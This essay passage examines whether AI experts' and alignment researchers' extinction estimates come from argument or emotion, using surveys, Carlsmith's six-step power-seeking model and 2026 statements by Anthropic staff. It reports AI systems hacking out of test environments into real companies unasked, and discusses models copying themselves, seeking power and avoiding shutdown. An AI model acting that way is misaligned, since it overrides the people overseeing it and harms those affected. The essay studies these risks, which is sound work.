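*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data on whether AI experts show the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. The study compared 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person read 15 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time, picked at random from a list of 71, and rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

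| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Average risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Average overall value | −4 | −20 |
| Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Correlation of risk with value | −0.42 | −0.75 |
| Correlation of likelihood with value | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Among both experts and the public, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, but this tendency was much weaker among the experts, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Differences in perceived benefit account for about 9% of the variation in risk ratings among experts and 41% among the public.

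If affect explains this, most laypeople have one overall feeling about AI that influences whatever they say about it, while an expert can more easily like AI and still think it's dangerous. But a general belief could have the same effect. Someone who thinks AI products don't work very well has good reason to expect more harm and less benefit from all of them, and laypeople may have to rely on such beliefs because they know little about particular applications.

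Experts may also rely on their feelings as much as the public does but differ less in what they feel. If nearly all AI academics were equally fond of AI, their fondness could lower all their risk ratings without producing any correlation between the two.

The difference between the groups disappears when we compare scenarios instead of people. Scenarios that seemed riskier on average also seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.53 among experts and −0.52 among the public. These correlations are weak evidence about affect, because the list included both the destruction of humanity and improvements in health.

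Of the survey's ratings, overall value comes closest to measuring affect, because respondents judged whether a development would be positive or negative. Brauner and colleagues used regression to predict this rating from the ratings of risk and benefit. With benefit held constant, a 10-point higher risk rating was associated with a value rating about 2 points lower among experts and 3.6 points lower among the public. With risk held constant, a 10-point higher benefit rating was associated with a value rating 6.2 points higher among experts and 7 points higher among the public. Together, risk and benefit explained 55% of the variation in experts' value ratings and 82% of the variation in the public's.

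This model treats value as a conclusion people reach by weighing risks against benefits, whereas in the affect heuristic the overall feeling comes first. The correlations fit both accounts. But if the affect heuristic is right, the experts' risk ratings depended less on their overall feeling than the public's did.

### Did experts expect what they liked?

The experts' ratings of likelihood, the only thing people rated that resembles a probability, are less reassuring. Experts who viewed the scenarios more favourably also thought them more likely, while the public's ratings showed almost no such relation.

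Wishful thinking would explain this, but so would a belief that AI is improving quickly. An expert who believes that will expect more of the scenarios to come true, and will also expect AI to do more of these things well enough to be useful. Both ratings would then rise even if the expert's feelings played no part.

Some individual scenarios also count against simple wishful thinking.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Value (experts) | Value (public) |
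|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 69 | 20 | 56 | 24 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | −92 | −66 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | −78 | −40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

The experts thought criminal misuse was almost certain, even though they gave it the worst value rating in the table. They were far more doubtful than the public that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, but they also rated that outcome more negatively. If disliking an outcome made it seem more likely to them, they should have rated it more likely than the public did. Perhaps people who have built a career on AI find the idea hard to accept, in which case feeling lowered their likelihood ratings. Or they may know of technical obstacles that make it implausible within ten years.

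I would be cautious about the public's figures here.

The average value rating for the destruction of humanity was only −43, which means many people didn't choose the worst answer. Some of them were probably careless or misread the question. Careless answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale, which would make the public seem less sure than they were that humanity will survive. The experts' figures are imprecise because only about 25 experts rated each scenario.

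The experts felt better about AI than the public did, which may have lowered their risk ratings, so their lower ratings aren't a sign of detachment either. In that respect they resemble the experts Sjöberg called promoters.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the experts were typically about 15 years younger. Rowe and Wright criticised older comparisons of experts and the public for the same problem. Only 57 of the 119 people in the expert group described themselves as an expert or a recognised authority.

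Both groups answered quickly. The typical expert finished in 9.5 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. Brauner and colleagues accept that the ratings captured affective reactions more than careful thought. An expert's considered estimate of extinction might depend less on feeling than these ratings did.

### Optimism among people who work on AI

Other surveys have found that people who work on AI are more positive about it than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises a comparison published in 2025 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 US-based people who had published on AI. Those who had published on AI were significantly more optimistic about its impact, particularly on medical care, the economy and education.

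Loakman and Lin ran a smaller survey of 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among the public, 83% had a negative view of AI's present impact on society, compared with 46% of practitioners. For its future impact, the figures were 77% and 51%. The survey recruited people through email lists, social media and a survey exchange site, so the percentages may not be typical of either group. But if they are roughly right, many people who work on AI don't feel good about its effect on society.

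People who like AI are more likely to choose a career in it, so the practitioners' optimism may have come before their expertise. Practitioners may also know more about what AI can do in research and healthcare, two of the areas where they were much more positive than the public. Loakman and Lin also raise a possible conflict of interest. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Such a rule could benefit practitioners' careers, but a career interest is different from a feeling about AI, just as it is different from a feeling about chemicals for toxicologists who work for chemical companies.

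Worries about AI are also different from estimates of its risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that University College London carried out in 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, a member of the team.

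Few AI researchers (3%) put extinction first among their worries, but this doesn't establish that they are calm about it or that their median estimate of 5% comes from evidence. People can have only one main worry. A researcher may put extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, because it is already happening. Another may be badly frightened of extinction but even more frightened of autonomous weapons. Researchers' choice of main worry may reflect what they feel, what they believe or how soon they expect each problem to arrive.

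One survey supports the idea that much of the disagreement about AI's effects comes from different beliefs about its abilities. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults. 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The staff and the public therefore seem to draw much the same conclusion about jobs from a given belief about what AI will be able to do.

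If the same is true of extinction, two people who feel the same way about AI could still give very different probabilities because they disagree about how capable it will become. However, the survey was about jobs, and feelings may have influenced what people expected AI to be able to do.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at the beliefs behind AI experts' concern. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, who all had either graduate-level training in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. They rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field took from common objections in earlier interviews with AI researchers.

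Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two groups overlapped. Since 77% of the experts said researchers should be concerned and 43% said the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

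A feeling about AI could explain why experts hold each set of beliefs together. Someone who finds AI sinister may accept every claim that makes it sound dangerous, just as someone who dislikes pesticides may see them as both risky and useless. But these beliefs also support each other logically. A system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, and a system that people can always switch off is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Disagreement about whether AI will have goals could by itself lead experts to disagree on most of the other questions.

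More than half of the experts agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. This belief had little correlation with the others. If a general like or dislike of AI lay behind most of the answers, we might expect it to influence this one too, since people are usually more willing to care about things they like. The low correlation is therefore some evidence against that explanation, but not strong evidence, because people can fear something and still care whether it suffers.

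Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Those who answered "soon" tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who answered "never" tended to disagree (1.8). The people who wanted the technology may have persuaded themselves that it would be easy to control, or they may have wanted it because they already believed that.

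### Familiarity with safety research

The experts who knew more about AI safety research were more concerned. Field asked how familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who were more familiar with it were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was only −0.23. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

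Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would mean that concern comes from information rather than alarm. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry could have come before their knowledge. Many sceptics may also have heard the basic argument, found it unconvincing and never bothered to learn the terminology.

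The safety researchers alone could account for much of the correlation, because they knew the terminology well and were far more concerned than everyone else. They made up only 9.3% of the sample. Their average answers to all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study, which makes them an even less reliable guide to their profession.

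The survey's response rate was about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. That would bias the estimated share of experts who were concerned more than the links between their beliefs. The links could still be misleading if people with strong opinions were more likely to reply, because the two camps would then look further apart than they are.

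### An emotional text that changed few minds

Field's survey included a small experiment. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the nine statements again. The first was an extract from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose for its vivid and emotionally resonant scenario of the near future. The second was a summary of concerns about AI's goals by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. The third was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about several technologies. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a news article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk.

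The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. The emotional text didn't stand out from the others. If AI experts' beliefs depended heavily on how they felt at that moment, the emotional text would probably have changed their views more than a news article did.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Field doesn't report how the texts made people feel, and a text chosen to be emotional may not move an expert. One participant, asked what was wrong with their text, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

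Even a large experiment with the same result would not rule out either explanation, because five minutes of reading is no more likely to change a long-held fear of AI or enthusiasm for it than a belief based on evidence. Similarly, when Kestin and Soares polled the audience at the Harvard talk, people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less than the others.

A better experiment would change how the experts feel while keeping the argument the same. For example, half of them could read a dry description of how an AI system might escape human control, while the rest read a frightening story containing the same claims. The experimenters would need to check that the story was more frightening and then ask both groups for a probability.

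### What Hinton meant by a gut feeling

Some prominent AI researchers admit that they haven't calculated their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI takes over at 10% to 20%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling".

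A gut feeling can simply be a judgment that a person can't fully explain, so Hinton's number isn't necessarily emotional, even if calling it a gut feeling makes it sound that way. Someone who glances at a jar of sweets may have a gut feeling that it holds about 400, and a native English speaker can sense that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule. Neither judgment requires affect. Decades of working with neural networks may have given Hinton a similar sense of what they can do.

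People can check a guess about how many sweets are in a jar by counting them, but nobody has been able to check a hunch about AI takeover. When someone can't list the steps behind a judgment, neither they nor anyone else can easily tell whether affect influenced it.

Hinton does sometimes appeal to emotion. In an interview reported in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave the same range and called it a wild guess. He then compared people to someone with a cute tiger cub, which he said was the best way to understand the danger "emotionally". He may have chosen the comparison to explain a belief he already held, or it may be part of why he finds the danger convincing.

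His public figure also reflects other people's opinions, though. In 2024, he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10% to 20% was more plausible given what others thought. Taking their views into account should make the figure depend less on his own feelings, unless they share those feelings.

Low estimates have the same problem. Axios also quotes Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, who says that any estimate is a wild guess but that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If Hinton's 10% to 20% is suspect because no calculation supports it, so is LeCun's confidence that an AI catastrophe is the less likely of the two.

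Many less famous researchers may not even have a settled hunch. *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most machine learning researchers have no belief that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe well. They will write a number on a survey if asked, but it isn't a probability they already had in mind.

If researchers make up a number when asked, a passing mood or a mild fondness for their field could easily influence it. Surveys could test for this by asking the same researchers again a few months later. Large, haphazard changes would suggest that they had no settled estimate. Steady answers would suggest that they did, though it could still rest on a long-standing feeling about AI.

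## Do alignment researchers' extinction figures come from argument or from alarm?

Alignment researchers are less likely than most machine learning researchers to make up a probability of extinction on the spot. Many have studied the question for years, and people in their field routinely put numbers on their beliefs. For example, the foundation Open Philanthropy told reviewers of a report on AI risk that it preferred even rough probabilities to words such as "plausible" and "significant risk" (*Alignment report reviewer questions*).

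An estimate of extinction risk is easier to criticise as a number than as a word, but the number doesn't show how a researcher arrived at it. Some figures may not be calculated at all, since according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

The field's figures also vary a lot. The safety leaders polled in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% to 10%. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, he says he is most persuaded by the general argument that AI systems will become very powerful, and gives less weight to specific stories. Specific stories are easier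 to picture and therefore more frightening, so his reasons sound more like argument than alarm, though people don't always know what has influenced them.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an Open Philanthropy report, is probably the best-known attempt to derive a probability of AI catastrophe step by step. It estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

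He split the scenario into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The first column of figures gives his estimates. The last two show hypothetical figures for a case where a feeling about AI multiplies or divides the odds of every step by 1.4.

| Step | Carlsmith | Odds × 1.4 | Odds ÷ 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 72% | 57% |
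| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 74% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that will | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 72% | 57% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 96% | 93% |
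| All six | about 5% | about 10% | about 2% |

Carlsmith's overall figure is the product of his six estimates:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the steps.

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joseph Carlsmith gives reasons for and against most steps of his argument. On the third step, he expects the goals of machine learning systems to be hard to control, but he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and far short of the disempowerment of humanity. A reader who disagrees can change the percentage for one step and see how the total changes, which isn't possible with a bare "10%".

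In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't publish new percentages for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

### Where feeling could enter

Carlsmith says in a footnote that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10%, an elevenfold range in odds, depending on his mood, which considerations are on his mind and so forth. This is unusually direct testimony, because an estimate that changes with mood while the evidence stays the same is affect-laden by definition. But he may have used "mood" loosely, and different considerations can come to mind without any change of feeling. Other forecasters could have equally unstable estimates and not have noticed or mentioned it.

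The hypothetical columns show how a small but consistent error in each step would affect Carlsmith's total. None of his estimates changes by more than about eight percentage points, but the total doubles or halves. We therefore can't tell from the two totals alone whether Carlsmith went from 5% to more than 10% because of a year of rapid progress in AI or because he took a slightly gloomier view of everything.

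Adding steps can also lower the total because, as Carlsmith notes, people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% for a step can reach at most 51% with three steps and 11% with ten. Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-step version, which also came to about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). But he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions and was used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate.

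Some readers thought the steps in Carlsmith's argument made his figure too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that he asked what would have to go wrong for catastrophe to happen, but could have asked what would have to go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. With the second question, every step is something people might fail at, so the risk tends to look larger. A calm reasoner could prefer either question, but someone who already feels that disaster is the default outcome will probably prefer the second.

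In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected more bluntly that a 5% chance of disaster implies 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He called this his immediate reaction and attributed it to the kind of world this looks like to him. So he was checking the calculation against an overall impression, which may or may not have been a feeling.

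Intuition can also overrule a calculation in the other direction. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes how its author assigned probabilities to 11 claims about AI and got 37.5%. That "seemed far too high", so the author adjusted it for various biases and other factors and got 3.38%. The adjustments divided the odds by about 17, a bigger change than most disagreements about a single step would make. It is often sensible to distrust a simple model when it gives a strange answer, but the final figure then depends heavily on what struck the author as strange.

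### The September 2026 statements

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training AI models there and at OpenAI, and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post and the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said this was because Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to get one.

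Hubinger also said the risk from existing models was low, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). He was worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself. Someone whose figure came from a general dread of AI would probably see a lot of danger in today's models too, so this distinction is some evidence that his estimate rests on a specific belief about the future.

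Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, set out his reasons in his own thread. He argued that developers can't program an AI to behave as they want, only nudge it towards better behaviour. He added that AIs from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. Insofar as there is a plan, he wrote, it is for AIs to become good enough at alignment to align their successors.

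These are arguments, and people can check some of the facts in them, but they don't explain why the figure should be 10% rather than 2% or 40%. Gold (2026) makes this complaint about Hubinger's number in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He accepts that AI poses serious risks but says such figures come mostly from prior beliefs and judgment, with no data, model or observations behind them. He is largely right about the lack of data, but it doesn't follow that the judgment is emotional, just as it didn't with Hinton's gut feeling.

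Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has revealed more of the structure behind his estimate. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If companies don't slow down, he sees about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within that year and significantly more than a 10% risk of takeover. A takeover that soon would presumably require superintelligence, so he must think that superintelligence built that quickly would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time (10% ÷ 1/3).

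That makes it easier to see where someone might disagree. A critic who thinks superintelligence is ten years away should give a much lower figure for the next year, even if they share all of Christiano's fears about what it would do.

Coxon's post says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". If so, their public statements may understate what they believe. But this doesn't show that fear caused their beliefs, since people who calmly conclude that they may die within ten years will probably be frightened too.

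Critics suspected a financial motive, because talk of powerful AI could raise the companies' valuations shortly before they go public. This is hard to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) that these concerns are decades old, so they can't be a publicity stunt by companies that didn't exist then. A financial interest can also lead someone to understate the risk. Carlsmith, who later moved to Anthropic, acknowledged in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that owning its equity might distort his incentives.

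### Why selection raises the average

People who think AI is very dangerous have more reason than others to work on making it safe. The Future of Life Institute's profile of Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, begins with the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", which few people who expect AI to go fine would have to answer. Turner answered that he thought AI would go very wrong by default.

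This kind of selection would raise the field's average estimate even if everyone in it reasoned without emotion. Suppose 1,000 researchers study the evidence calmly and still disagree, with 600 putting the risk at 1%, 300 at 5% and 100 at 30%. Their average is 5.1%. Now suppose each person's chance of going into alignment work equals their risk estimate. Six people from the first group would join, 15 from the second and 30 from the third. The average among these 51 people would be 19% and the median 30%, compared with a median of 1% among the original 1,000.

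Whenever the chance of joining is proportional to the estimate, the average among those who join is

m + v/m

where m is the average of everyone's estimates and v is their variance. In the example, this gives 0.051 + 0.0072/0.051 ≈ 0.19. If everybody agreed, v would be zero and selection would make no difference. It matters a lot for AI because people disagree so much.

Selection also affects accuracy. Some of the 100 people who said 30% will have made an honest mistake that raised their estimate, while other people will have stayed out of the field because a mistake lowered theirs. So the people who join will have made more mistakes that raised their estimates than mistakes that lowered them. The same process would make estimates too low among people who build AI, if those who saw the most danger chose other careers.

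A high average among alignment researchers is therefore poor evidence of alarm, as is the strong concern among the few safety researchers in Field's survey. The number of worried people at AI companies isn't very informative by itself either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees signed a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, but people who weren't worried had little reason to sign.

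Marks's remark that more senior employees tend to be more concerned is more interesting because it compares people inside the companies. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models. But they may have joined earlier, when people who wanted such a job were more likely to have a strong interest in AI's long-term effects.

### What happens after people join

Joining the field could also change what people believe. Carlsmith writes that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who are far more likely to be concerned about it than a random group of people. He expects this to influence his thinking in ways unrelated to the truth. He tried to adjust his probabilities for this but found it difficult.

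An alignment researcher who came to think the risk of extinction was 0.01% would lose the main reason for doing the job and might disappoint friends. These pressures could keep estimates high even without any dread of AI, and they are similar to the identity-protective reasoning that Kahan and colleagues proposed for political issues.

Alignment researchers do criticise each other's figures, though. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that catastrophe is more than 98% likely if anyone builds superintelligence. The post draws on earlier work by Christiano and Carlsmith. Its author, who still wants people to take AI risk seriously, also worries that such overconfidence has damaged the issue's credibility. Still, arguing for 20% against 98% may be much easier in this community than arguing for one in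 a million.

### Did the worry or the belief come first?

An extinction estimate is affect-laden if worry produced it, as when someone who finds AI sinister accepts weak arguments that it will kill everyone. Someone who follows an argument to an unwelcome conclusion and then loses sleep over it is also worried, but the worry didn't produce the estimate. Both people might say exactly the same things in an interview, so it helps to know whether the worry or the belief came first.

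*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer read an essay by Yudkowsky in 2022, was "freaked out" and found it intellectually convincing. But the danger "didn't feel that real", and the writer didn't do much about it. It began to feel real only in 2026, after AI systems attacked the infrastructure of the company Hugging Face.

The author seems to have accepted an argument years before the feeling came, but without fully believing its conclusion. They say that until the incident they were sceptical "deep down" that AI could cause extinction within the next few years. The attack then supplied both evidence and a vivid image, and it isn't clear which of them changed the author's mind.

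Marks says he works on safety because he hopes to make extinction less likely, so in his case the belief led to the career. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* quotes Turner, who wrote in September 2026 that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job". It also says he left Google DeepMind over concerns like Coxon's. But the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) attributes his resignation to a military contract, so it is not a good example of someone leaving a job out of fear of extinction.

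Worry and belief can also reinforce each other. A researcher may start to worry for good reasons, then spend more time thinking about how things could go wrong, and raise their estimate because disaster has become easier to imagine. In that case, the belief came first, but the present figure still comes partly from worry.

### What debate changed

After four months of debate in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median extinction estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. If alarm kept estimates high mainly by stopping people from hearing the other side, such long discussions with sceptics should have lowered the experts' estimates. But critics doubted that the participants had really engaged with each other.

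The Forecasting Research Institute later looked into this through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were divided into a concerned group, who put the risk at 25%, and sceptics, who put it at 0.1%. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end. The two groups still converged very little, and Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought them closer.

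The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. It asked participants how they would revise their estimates if various things happened by 2030. On average, learning the answer to the best of these questions could be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

One question was whether an independent body would conclude that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Without it, their estimate should fall to about 0.09%, so they expected the answer to change their estimate very little.

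The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups may have interpreted that description differently. Still, the sceptics weren't assuming that AI would stay weak, and over 1,000 years they thought a terrible outcome almost as likely as the concerned group did.

Karger concluded that the disagreement came from different expectations about the long run and from deeper differences in world view, such as whether the world is fragile or resilient and how well governments respond to danger. In the tournament, people who worried more about one threat to humanity also tended to worry more about others.

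### Feelings, priors and world views

Two people can keep disagreeing without either being emotional. Under Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another. The sceptics' move from 0.1% to 1% corresponds to a factor of about 10. If the concerned group gave the same evidence the same weight, they would go from 25% to 77%, and the gap between the groups would grow from about 25 percentage points to 76, even though both had learned equally from the evidence.

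We should therefore expect people with very different priors, the probabilities they start with, to keep disagreeing. However, a feeling about AI could have shaped those priors, so the same question applies to them.

World views can also produce different priors. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that current systems improve parts of themselves within limits set by people, which is very different from the runaway self-improvement that worries Hubinger. He also believes that reality extends beyond the physical world and doubts that the mind's creative powers reduce to calculation. Anyone who believes this will probably expect less of machines, however they feel about them. But Klainerman also complains that similar predictions about mathematics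 demoralise young mathematicians, which is a reason to dislike the predictions but not evidence that they are wrong.

Correlations between worries about different risks don't show whether extinction figures come from argument or alarm. A person who thinks institutions are fragile has good reason to expect more trouble from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but a generally anxious person would also expect more trouble from all three.

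If both camps estimated all six of Carlsmith's steps, their answers could help separate these explanations. People who disagree mainly about the pace of AI progress should differ most on the first step, and people who disagree about whether society can correct its mistakes should differ most on the fourth and fifth. A general dread of AI might raise all the estimates, including the second, which is largely about what is useful and profitable.

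Researchers could also test Carlsmith's remark about his mood by asking alignment researchers and sceptics to record their mood and their extinction estimate every week for six months, along with any news that had changed their minds. If the estimates rose in weeks when their mood was low and there was no such news, feeling would be a likely cause.

A training programme in alignment could separate selection from the influence of colleagues by surveying its applicants before choosing among them and again two years later. People who narrowly got in should be much like those who narrowly missed out. If the two groups' estimates were equally high at the start and remained equal, selection would explain most of the field's high average. If the successful applicants became more worried than the others, they must have learned something or picked up the worry from the people around them. Measuring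 dread in both surveys would show whether their feelings had changed first.

The sceptics and the concerned group have already said how they would respond to certain events by 2030, so the institute can check whether they do. If an independent body finds that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off, and the sceptics stay at 0.1%, then their low estimate must rest partly on something other than the reasons they gave. If the concerned group gets the reassuring evidence it asked for and stays at 25%, the same is true of its high estimate.

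## Should a figure be discounted if feeling helped to produce it?

If tests like these showed that worry had raised an alignment researcher's estimate, we still wouldn't know whether to discount it. Discounting it makes sense if she would have been just as worried whatever the actual risk, but not if she is responding to something real that she can't put into words.

### When is a feeling evidence?

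A feeling is evidence of a danger only if people are more likely to have it when the danger is real than when it isn't. In terms of odds,

odds with the feeling = odds without it × P(feeling if the danger is real) / P(feeling if it isn't)

The argument for discounting is that a feeling can raise an estimate without being evidence of danger. A man who is terrified of flying feels the same before every flight, whether or not anything is wrong with the plane. His terror has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change his estimate of the chance of a crash. If it has raised the estimate, he should bring it back down.

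Suppose an engineer feels uneasy about a machine without knowing why, and she has felt this way about 60% of the machines that later failed and 20% of those that didn't. Her unease is three times as likely when a machine is going to fail, so it would raise a 2% estimate of the chance of failure to about 6%. She would be wrong to ignore it just because she can't explain it. But if her unease came from an inspection report she had already taken into account, raising the estimate again would count the same evidence twice.

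People who defend relying on feelings often cite Damasio's patients, who had lost theirs and made terrible decisions. Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), describes a gambling experiment in which such patients willingly took risks that other people found unacceptable. This is good evidence that feelings can guide people well, but gamblers in a laboratory soon find out whether they have won or lost, so their feelings can adjust to the results, while nobody's feelings about human extinction have had the chance to adjust in this way.

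Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, also cites a 2007 finding that scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology. Since the scientists knew more, she attributes their fears to a rational understanding of the risks. That may be right, but the finding concerned only some of the risks, and Siegrist and colleagues found in the same year that the public worried more than experts.

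The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much more suspicious of the public's fears, but in *The Laws of Fear* (2001) he argues that affect always rests on some kind of thinking. People who feel bad about nuclear power, for example, have beliefs about what it does. Trying to remove the feeling from their estimate might therefore remove a sound belief too.

### How bad and how likely

Most defenders of emotion don't claim that it reveals probabilities. Roeser (2007) accepts that intuitions are a bad guide to the size of a risk, but argues that they are legitimate, and perhaps unavoidable, in judging whether the risk is morally acceptable.

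Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average. Roeser thinks a single catastrophe can be morally worse than a steady series of small accidents, partly because people can learn from small accidents and reduce the harm. Someone who feels worse about the second technology may have noticed this difference. But the feeling is no reason to put the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000.

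Roeser (2020) argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* that people need empirical knowledge to get the facts right, logic to reason consistently and emotion to grasp what matters morally. All three are fallible, and none can replace another. She is more cautious about fear and disgust than about sympathy or indignation, because fear and disgust can be responses to false beliefs about the facts.

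Dan Kahan, who proposed the theory of motivated numeracy, argues in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) that feelings help people see which attitude to a risk fits their values. After a school shooting, he says, egalitarians picture the dead children and see more risk in guns, while individualists picture staff who weren't allowed to carry guns and see more risk in gun control. He doesn't regard either response as biased.

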